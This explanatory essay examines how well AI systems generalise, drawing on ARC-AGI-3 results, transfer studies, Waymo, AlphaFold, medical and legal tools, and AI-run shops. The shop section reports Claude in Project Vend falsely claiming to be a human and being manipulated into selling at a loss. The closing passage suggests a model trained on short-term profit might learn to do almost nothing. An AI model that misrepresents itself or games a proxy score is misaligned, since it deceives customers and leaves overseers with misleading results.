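A harness that contains someone's ideas about how to win can raise a model's score on one game without helping it on another. In early trials, researchers designed harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Foundation concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses partly measure the intelligence of the people who built them.

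Several teams have reported near-perfect scores this way on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which developers can study in advance. NVIDIA (2026) says its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. To show how little such scores prove, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on these games by replaying human moves.

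### Systems built for the contest

Contest entries have to run without internet access on limited hardware, which rules out the largest commercial models, but the entries still did surprisingly well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. GPT-6 Astra scored about ten points less with the standard harness, though on a different set of private games. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25%.

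These systems can be large. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started from an open model with 176 billion parameters and compressed it to fit the contest's hardware, partly by removing some of its specialised components. In each game, the agent tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code. The agent scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games.

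*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes another offline entry, built on the same open model, that scored 16.53% on hidden contest games. The two scores may come from different games, but the gap is so wide that most of it probably comes from what each team added to the model. Frieder's additions included reinforcement learning on records of the agent at work, used in one submission for each test. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than a single trick.

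So the contest systems are specialists built on a generalist, an open model that could already program and reason. In Chollet's terms, each game was new to the system, but its developers knew what type of game to expect. This generalisation is useful, but it is narrower than a commercial model's success with a harness that nobody designed for games.

Specialised models with little general knowledge can also solve some unfamiliar puzzles. The 2025 winner on ARC-AGI-2 used a model with 4 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on artificial puzzles, then updated its weights during the test. In 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That model is about 2,300 times smaller than Frieder's was before compression, so it can't have stored much knowledge of anything besides puzzles.

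### How new were the games?

Even if a test is kept private, its puzzles can closely resemble a model's training data. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-2, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. After millions of these, hardly any puzzle in the real test would be very different from something in training, so the model would need little ability to adapt.

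The Foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. Its training data had evidently included a good deal of ARC material.

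Some cheaper models score much higher on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% and 2.82%. Practice on grid puzzles could explain the gap if it raised ARC-AGI-2 scores without making the models much better at learning new things. The gap doesn't prove this, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 also require far more steps and a good memory.

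The same doubt applies to the high scores on ARC-AGI-3. The 25 public games had been available for more than five months when GPT-6 Astra came out, and a developer could have generated many more like them. The designers made the private games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics, so memorised solutions would be no use. But training on thousands of similar games might still teach a model good habits, such as testing each key in turn and looking for what changes. Outsiders can't check whether Astra had a lot of this practice. If it did, its score would be due more to what its training covered, and would be weaker evidence of how well it handles tasks that aren't games.

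ARC Prize calls Astra a step-function change in what leading models can do, but not AGI. The games have fixed goals and are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can test a rule once and rely on it. By contrast, a shop that sends the same apology to two customers may get two very different replies, and it gets no message when it has succeeded. According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

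### Easy questions, asked more than once

Models that can learn unfamiliar games can still get questions wrong that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 such questions, each based on one that some model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%.

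The drop to 86% could mostly reflect occasional mistakes adding up, rather than models being confused by small changes to a question. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets five answers in a row right 0.97⁵ of the time, which is also about 86%.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the mistakes, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. A model can therefore be far along the spectrum in one kind of task and well behind in another that people would consider easier.

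### Does practice in one subject help with others?

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a finished model can handle something new. Researchers can also study generalisation by training a model on one subject and measuring how its other abilities change. They ran many such experiments in 2025, mostly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Reinforcement learning seems to transfer better than imitation, in which a model trains on example answers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues taught a model a card game in which the player combines four cards with arithmetic to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15%, while further imitation training lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the researchers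 trained the model with compass directions and tested it with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation lowered it to 1.3%.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open models that developers had trained to reason. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other areas, such as science questions, planning or following instructions. The researchers then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The copies trained with reinforcement learning generalised well to other subjects, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

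Training on one task can also improve a model's performance on a task that looks quite different. In *Logic-RL* (2025), Xie, Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. The model's score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, more than doubled, and its score on the easier AMC rose by 38%. The puzzles contain no school mathematics, so the model must have improved at something more general, such as checking its work.

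*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that could explain why results differ so much. The researchers collected 92,000 problems in six areas. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on other areas, but made real progress in logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on those areas. Mathematics, programming and science are also the three that appear most in pre-training data. Further training in one area may therefore help a model use what it already knows about another, without giving it much ability in areas it knows little about.

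*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading. When the researchers trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models with random rewards, its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out abilities the model already had. Random rewards generally did not help other families of models. Since the three previous studies also trained Qwen models, some of the transfer they found may be peculiar to that family.

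Sun and colleagues found with their robot puzzles that reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills as well as bring out existing ones, but the model practised the same kind of puzzle that it learned to solve. The experiments as a whole are evidence that skills transfer between subjects a model already knows fairly well. They are much weaker evidence that practice in mathematics will make a model good at something it has barely encountered.

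### Sutskever's claim

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thought models were like an extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. He expected a student who practised for only 100 hours and also did well to have a better career. He also suspected that companies choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would make models look better in tests than in use.

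The interview's claim about how quickly models can pick up an unfamiliar task is out of date as a general statement. Ten months later, a model was learning new games in ARC-AGI-3 from less experience than people needed.

The claim that people need less data than AI systems to learn a new task is stronger if it also counts what each learned from beforehand. Children hear fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on similar amounts of text. The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier was trained on 7 terabytes of text, which is more than a trillion words, or over 10,000 times as many. The comparison isn't exact, because people also learn from sight and touch and are born with abilities that evolved. Still, nobody has trained a model on as few words as a child hears that can then learn new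 games as a child does.

The transfer studies also support Sutskever's view, though they used small models from the year he was speaking. What a model learns through training often carries over only to subjects close to the one it practised. Astra's weights didn't change during the games. It worked out the rules from what it observed and kept them in its notes and reasoning, which is also why the harness made such a difference. Current systems seem to generalise much better when they apply what they already know to a new situation than when they must learn a new skill through training.

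## Where is training on the task itself enough?

If practice mainly helps with closely related work, the obvious way to make a system good at a task is to train it on that task. In 2020, Ngo expected this task-based approach to work well wherever developers could gather a lot of data. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalisation-based approach did. He also thought it might automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics, given the right training data.

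The prediction about cars is bolder because it specifies which approach will succeed first. The prediction about the professions is only that direct training might work, so a general model becoming an excellent lawyer would not disprove it.

Driverless taxis now crash far less often than human drivers on city streets, and AlphaFold, a program built for a single problem in biology, won its makers a Nobel Prize. In medicine, law and mathematics, general models have matched or overtaken many specialised systems. But the general models that do best at mathematics were also trained heavily on it, which makes the forecast harder to judge.

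### What makes a task data-rich

Go is close to ideal for training on the task itself because practice games are easy to generate, each game has a clear result, and the rules never change. Other tasks have some of these advantages but rarely all of them.

| Task | Examples | Score | Simulation | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | As many as the developer wants | Win or loss | Nearly free | Complete |
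| Predicting a protein's shape | Many measured shapes | Distance from the measured shape | Limited | Complete |
| Reading breast scans | Many scans with later diagnoses | Whether the woman had cancer | Difficult | High, though scanners change |
| Driving | Millions of miles a week | Crashes and traffic violations | Good but imperfect | High, apart from roadworks and surprises |
| Proving theorems | Many, and easy to vary | A computer can check a formal proof | Cheap | Complete |
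| Advising a legal client | Many documents, often confidential | Unclear, sometimes for years | Difficult | Low, as laws and circumstances change |

Even a huge number of examples may be of little use without a score. A law firm might own a million old contracts, but if nobody recorded which clauses later caused trouble, a program can learn what contracts look like without learning which ones are good.

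The examples also have to include rare cases. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars covers 3 million miles a week, or 156 million a year. It would encounter an event that happens once in 10 million miles, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry, about 16 times a year. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter it once in a thousand years on average. The fleet can therefore learn about each kind of rare event separately.

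Now suppose there are also a million kinds of event that each happen once in a billion miles. The fleet will meet one of them every thousand miles, but after a year about 86% of the kinds will still be new to it. More driving reduces that share very slowly, so the developer has to simulate the missing events or give the cars some ability to work out what an unfamiliar scene means.

### Driving

Waymo, a sister company of Google, provides more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week in American cities. Crashes are too rare to be the only measure of driving quality, so Waymo trained a second AI system, the Critic, to identify bad driving, from breaking traffic laws to braking uncomfortably. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic examines the millions of miles the cars drive each week and tens of billions more in simulation.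 The simulated traffic reacts to the car, so Waymo can use reinforcement learning without endangering anyone. Detailed maps make the setting more stable because they show the car a street's permanent features in advance, so it can focus on what has changed.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less frequent, with about three where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

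In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Driverless-car companies have had to report scrapes that people would never mention to the police, so the researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report. They found that the cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than people, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco the cars had only 35% fewer crashes overall, and in Austin they crashed slightly more often than people, though on few miles.

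Waymo's current system relies partly on a general model, as well as on training for the driving task itself. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Waymo model with two parts. One part reacts quickly, using combined signals from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. The other is a vision-language model, which handles images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's general model Gemini, then fine-tuned it on driving. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the fast part may detect no obstacle in that lane, while the vision-language model can suggest turning round.

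General models have also improved the simulator. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes how Waymo adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a vast range of videos and generates interactive 3D scenes. The adapted model can simulate events the fleet would almost never film, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This is one way to address the million kinds of rare event, although the realism of a simulated elephant is limited by what Genie learned about elephants.

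Waymo's driving system was probably much safer than human drivers when it still relied mainly on training for driving, before general models had a large part in it. NBC Bay Area covered a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of 25.3 million driverless miles up to July 2024. The cars had led to nine insurance claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have been expected to cause 78 and 26. In October 2024, Waymo (2024) was still describing the combination of its driving experience with general language and vision models as its "next generation". Even now, Waymo finds vision-language models too slow to control a car and too weak at judging space.

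Waymo's cars have done less well on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company paused freeway rides in every state. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo knew of no injuries or collisions in these incidents, and that this was the second such pause of the year. After the first, Waymo told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Waymo made changes and resumed the rides, but its cars kept entering closures.

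Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so the 82% doesn't measure how safe the cars are there. Closures are also a natural weak point for a system that learns from experience of particular roads, because the lanes haven't moved but cars must no longer use them. Someone who understands what traffic cones are for doesn't need practice with every arrangement of them. But we can't tell from the incidents whether the cars failed to detect the closures or failed to understand them. The company was also using general models by this time, so we can't blame the incidents entirely on the task-based approach.

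Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, points out that Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of the recorded miles were driven by older versions. He also prefers "highly automated" to "autonomous", because remote staff help when a car has trouble. With those reservations, Ngo's forecast about cars has come true on city streets, but nobody has yet shown that the cars are superhuman on freeways.

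### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind designed AlphaFold to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids.

When DeepMind trained the second version of AlphaFold, a public database held about 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had measured over decades. The distance between the predicted and actual positions of a protein's atoms gives a clear score, and the laws of physics that determine its shape don't change. DeepMind's researchers also built knowledge of biology into the design. AlphaFold compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together during evolution. To get more examples, the researchers had the program predict the shapes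 of about 350,000 other proteins and trained it on the predictions with the highest confidence scores.

In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so AlphaFold can't have memorised the answers. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. DeepMind has since released predictions for over 200 million proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

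AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins that switch between several shapes or have no fixed shape. In 2023, Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions directly with laboratory data and found that even some with very high confidence scores were wrong in places. They recommended treating the predictions as valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments without replacing them.

Meta tried something closer to the generalisation-based approach. It trained a language model on protein sequences by hiding some amino acids and having the model fill them in, much as other models learn to predict missing words. Meta then built ESMFold, which predicts protein shapes using what the model had learned. ESMFold was up to 60 times faster than AlphaFold but less accurate overall. Meta also trained ESMFold on measured shapes, so it isn't a pure example of generalisation.

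AlphaFold is probably the clearest case of what Ngo had in mind, though his forecast didn't mention proteins. It predicts the structures of new proteins very well but can't do anything else.

### Medicine

Reading breast scans is also a good candidate for direct training, and a large randomised trial in Sweden tested how much it helps. Two radiologists normally read each scan there. In the AI group, commercial software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that scans scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

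*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who didn't have cancer. For every thousand women screened with AI, doctors later found 1.55 cancers that the screening had missed, compared with 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its main aim, which was to rule out a result more than 20% worse with AI. *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&health, 2026) describes an earlier analysis, which found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

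This is strong evidence that narrow software can improve performance on a medical task, but a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that the software can do the task alone. The trial also had no group in which radiologists used a general model, so it can't show which approach is better.

Answering doctors' questions is a different kind of task, since the questions vary enormously and good answers are harder to score. Here the comparisons between specialised and general models conflict. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, challenged the idea that clinical tools are more reliable than general models. A later version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives some of its scores:

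| | Best general model | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing exam questions | 97.4% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Realistic medical conversations | 88.0% | 62.6% | 61.3% |

OpenEvidence and UpToDate are AI tools for doctors. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians. But one reviewer thought the first version of the study had "fundamental flaws" in its design and conclusions, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026).

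*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite result. In the study, 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The 620 main questions were ones doctors had asked OpenEvidence, and each physician judged questions in their own specialty. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

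OpenEvidence had an advantage because the questions came from its own users and it sent out the surveys. About half of the physicians had accounts with it, and its lead was smaller, but still present, among those who didn't. On questions from an outside benchmark, its accuracy result fell to +14.1. Every system also did better when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer. But bias among the physicians is unlikely to explain OpenEvidence's whole lead, since language models that judged the same pairs generally agreed on the winner.

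OpenEvidence did best on the quality of its sources, at +38.8, which suggests that much of its value lies in finding and citing good medical literature. It is a language model, so the comparison is mostly between general models and one that a company has adapted for doctors. Neither study compares a narrow system with a general one.

A cleaner test is to compare a medical model with the model its developers started from. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests how well models assess medical research articles, finds that such pairs often score about the same, and in several cases the original did better. On questions about HIV, *HIVMedQA* (2025) reports that medical fine-tuning gave no advantage over general models except in Google's MedGemma. The paper suggests that training on a narrow set of medical texts can reduce the flexibility a model needs for ambiguous cases.

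Size seems to matter more than specialisation. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on clinical cases, and general models consistently beat medical ones. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the models the paper singles out, at 39.2%. However, a medical version of Google's open model Gemma, with only 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, close to the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%. Specialising may therefore still be worthwhile for a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers.

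Ngo's forecast holds up for breast scans, at least in its claim that direct training can achieve a lot. For medical questions, general models have overtaken most models with extra medical training, though a well-designed tool built on a language model may still do better. Whether any of these systems could take over most of a doctor's tasks is a much larger question. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, notes that there is little independent evidence on whether they improve patients' health.

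### Law

Legal AI products resemble OpenEvidence more than AlphaFold. Most connect a general language model to a library of laws and court decisions. The software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. This makes the product specialised, but most of its ability to read and reason comes from general training.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, is probably the best experiment on the difference. Law students did six realistic tasks with Vincent AI, a legal product of this kind, with OpenAI's general reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools made the students faster and generally improved their work. The general model added more depth to their analysis but also led to some invented facts and sources. Students with Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI.

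In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three legal products with ChatGPT on about 200 legal research questions. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, while a group of lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal products. As in medicine, the main advantage of the specialised products was that they were better at citing authoritative sources.

Both comparisons involve models that are now old, and research questions are only part of a lawyer's work. The comparisons don't support the idea that a system needs heavy training on legal tasks to do them well. But they can't refute Ngo's forecast either, because neither involved training a narrow legal system on a large collection of scored legal work. Such a collection would be hard to build, since much legal work is confidential and its quality may become clear only if there is a dispute.

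### Mathematics

Mathematics offers a better way to score answers than law or medicine does, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In 2024, DeepMind used this kind of checking to build two specialised systems.

AlphaGeometry solves geometry problems by combining a language model with a program that makes logical deductions. The program derives everything it can from the diagram. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. To train the model, the researchers generated random diagrams, had the program deduce facts about them, and worked backwards to find which extra points and lines each proof needed. This produced about 100 million examples without any human proofs. The system solved 25 of 30 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for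 top school students, while the average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

AlphaProof covers other areas of mathematics. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements, many of which were variations on the same problem. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them and learned from its successes by reinforcement learning, much as AlphaZero learned Go. When a problem was especially hard, it also practised on variations of that problem.

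Together, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

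A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and worked within the time limit for human contestants. Google had replaced its specialised systems with a version of Gemini.

These models were less narrow than AlphaProof, but they too had been trained on mathematics. Google said it had trained its model on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of high-quality solutions and added some general advice on olympiad problems to its instructions. OpenAI's Alexander Wei attributed the company's result to general-purpose reinforcement learning rather than a narrow method for the contest. But a general method can still involve a lot of mathematical practice. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published more about its training in 2025. Reinforcement learning on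 problems with checkable answers raised one of its models' scores from about 16% to over 70% on AIME, the American school mathematics competition.

In 2026, AI solved problems that no person had solved. In an early case, in January, the general model GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system the company Harmonic designed for mathematics, together solved number 728 in a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle produced the formal proof. By July, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol had also solved open problems.

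Nobody can memorise the solution to an open problem, so these results show generalisation within mathematics, but they don't show that the ability came from training on other things. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, even with the better settings. A model that can do research mathematics but struggles with simple games has probably gained a lot from training on mathematics.

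General models have clearly overtaken systems like AlphaProof at the olympiad, but they were also trained directly on mathematics, so their success doesn't show that generalisation has beaten direct training. After learning from broad text, they were trained on a huge number of mathematical problems with checkable answers, the kind of data Ngo thought the task-based approach would need. The results alone therefore can't settle whether his forecast for mathematics was right. Working out how much each approach contributed would require a model whose only mathematical training came from ordinary text.

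## Which kinds of work need generalisation?

A company's ten-year strategy takes about ten years to check, whereas a computer can check a formal proof in seconds. Ngo expected AI to learn jobs like running a company mainly by generalising from other work. General models have lost money running small shops and have done poorly at open-ended research. When the goal is fixed, though, the best one now chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts. None of these trials included a system trained mainly on running companies, so they can't show which approach will succeed at such jobs first.

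### The chief executive

A chief executive's work includes setting the company's direction, deciding whom to hire and writing speeches. Ngo pointed out that the right choice in each case depends on the company's industry, size, location and culture, its relationships with competitors and governments, and how all of these will change over decades.

This makes the job very hard to simulate. A Go program practises on a perfect copy of the game, but a simulated company would need customers, rivals and regulators that behave like real ones. Real companies provide too little data to learn from, because there have been few chief executives and reinforcement learning often needs billions of training steps even for much simpler tasks.

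Ngo allowed that an enormous research effort, helped by other task-based systems, might succeed in training AI directly to run a company. But he expected AI that generalises to be good at the job well before then. Developers would train it on data-rich tasks that might look nothing like management, such as following instructions in a simulated world, and it would apply the planning and learning skills it gained there to running a company. He cited humans as a precedent, since they can run companies even though evolution didn't prepare them for it.

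The comparison slightly overstates how well humans generalise, because most chief executives have spent decades in related jobs, though even that is little practice compared with what machines get.

### How much practice the records contain

Suppose a developer gets complete records from 500 large companies for the past 20 years, and each chief executive made ten major decisions a year. The records would contain 500 × 20 × 10 = 100,000 decisions. A billion training steps is 10,000 times that number.

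This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a training step in a game may be a single move, while buying a rival company is more like a whole game. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing itself, needed about 5 million practice games, only about 50 times the estimated number of decisions. Including a million small businesses at the same rate would add 200 million decisions, but few small businesses keep such records, and running a small business such as a bakery is not much like running an airline.

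A bigger problem is that we can learn little from each outcome. Suppose one way of handling takeovers raises a company's profit margin on average by one percentage point more than another, while luck moves the margin with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 800 examples of each method, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/800), or half a point, which is just small enough to tell the methods apart with reasonable confidence. Each lesson therefore takes 1,600 decisions, so 100,000 decisions yield about 60 lessons.

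Those lessons would also be averages over very different companies. If the best choice depends on a company's industry, country and size, then ten industries, ten countries and three sizes make 300 combinations. Each would have about 333 decisions, which is too few to learn even one lesson.

The outcomes also arrive late. If a decision's effects take five years to appear, the 25,000 most recent decisions have no outcome yet, while the oldest ones were made before the first iPhone. The records also don't include what would have happened if the executive had chosen differently, whereas a Go program can return to an earlier position and try another move.

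A system could learn more from the records by recognising what an airline's takeover has in common with a supermarket's, but that is already generalisation. The estimate is therefore a strong argument against training a system from scratch on company records, but a weaker one against fine-tuning a language model on them, since pre-trained models can learn from much less data. The 7-billion-parameter model that improved at school mathematics, for instance, did so after training on only 5,000 logic puzzles. An AI chief executive may well be a general model with some training in business, which would put it somewhere in the middle of Ngo's spectrum.

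### Scientists, entrepreneurs and policymakers

Ngo thought roughly the same argument applied to entrepreneurs, policymakers and scientists who reshape their fields. These jobs are short of data for somewhat different reasons.

Scientific revolutions are rare, and past ones are hard to reuse as practice for AI because a model trained on modern textbooks has already seen their results. In May 2026, the newsletter Import AI expressed strong confidence that AI would keep improving at engineering, but described the evidence that it could produce paradigm-shifting insights as thin, partly because "there are relatively few of these".

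Open-ended science also has no goal that anyone can specify in advance. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, discussed this in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a debate about AI that improves its own successors. According to 张's summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill distinguished such science from research with a clear, measurable target. His example was the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games when Alec Radford, then at OpenAI, chose to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Improving scores at games would not have led to GPT.

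Entrepreneurs have more examples to learn from, because people start a huge number of companies and most outcomes eventually show up in the accounts. But luck has a large effect on those outcomes, and a good idea is worth much less once somebody else has used it, because anyone who copies a successful start-up has to compete with it.

Policymakers have very few comparable cases. There are about 200 countries, and a government may reform its pension system only once in a generation. People also disagree about what a good result would be, so more data wouldn't settle how to judge a policy. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who took part in the same debate, expects that deciding "what we actually want" will be the last part of the work left to humans.

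### A checklist for data-poor work

These cases suggest six questions to ask about a job. The table applies them to customer support at a large online retailer, AI research, and running a large company.

| | Customer support | AI research | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there many past cases? | Millions | Many experiments, few major new methods | Few |
| Do results come quickly? | Within days | Hours for an experiment, years for a research direction | After years |
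| Do results depend more on skill than luck? | Mostly | Usually, if researchers repeat the experiment | Often not |
| Do people agree on what success is? | Largely | On a benchmark score, but not on which questions matter | Partly |
| Is practice cheap to simulate? | Fairly, with AI playing the customers | Yes for small experiments, no for the largest | No |
| Do old cases stay useful? | For common problems | For a few years | For some decisions |

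An unfavourable answer to one question doesn't necessarily rule out a narrow system. Simulation can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does in Go. But even a fast simulation that takes little compute is of little help if people don't agree on how to score the results.

Customer support at this scale suits direct training well, although the small shoe shop would still have to rely on what a model had learned elsewhere. The chief executive's job suits it poorly by nearly every criterion. Some parts of AI research suit it better than others. Epoch AI has divided this research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

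### Shops and cafés run by AI

The closest thing to a trial of an AI chief executive is a series of experiments with much smaller businesses. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, first had models run a simulated vending machine business called Vending-Bench. In 2025, a modified version of Claude ran a real shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees goad it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude for this job, but saw clear ways to improve on most of its failures.

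*Wall Street Journal* reporters also manipulated a later machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Game-playing systems practise extensively against opponents who want to beat them, but a shopkeeper has to recognise when a friendly customer has started trying to take advantage.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the vending machine led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. One shop in San Francisco has an AI manager called Luna. In August 2026, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had to be reminded of the policy it had written. A month later, the shop was losing money but its employees were satisfied, according to *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*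 (Schäfer).

A Stockholm café managed by an AI called Mona has had similar trouble. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

The newest trial used the strongest models available. Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The models had bank accounts, payment systems, web hosting and email, and could create other agents to work for them. They had to deliver products within 24 hours and sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours. Astra came first, with an average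 loss of $89 and no sales.

Astra's win illustrates why late outcomes are a problem. A developer who can't wait years to see whether a business succeeds has to use an early substitute, such as profit after three days. The best way to score well on that substitute was to spend very little, so a model trained on it might learn to do almost nothing.

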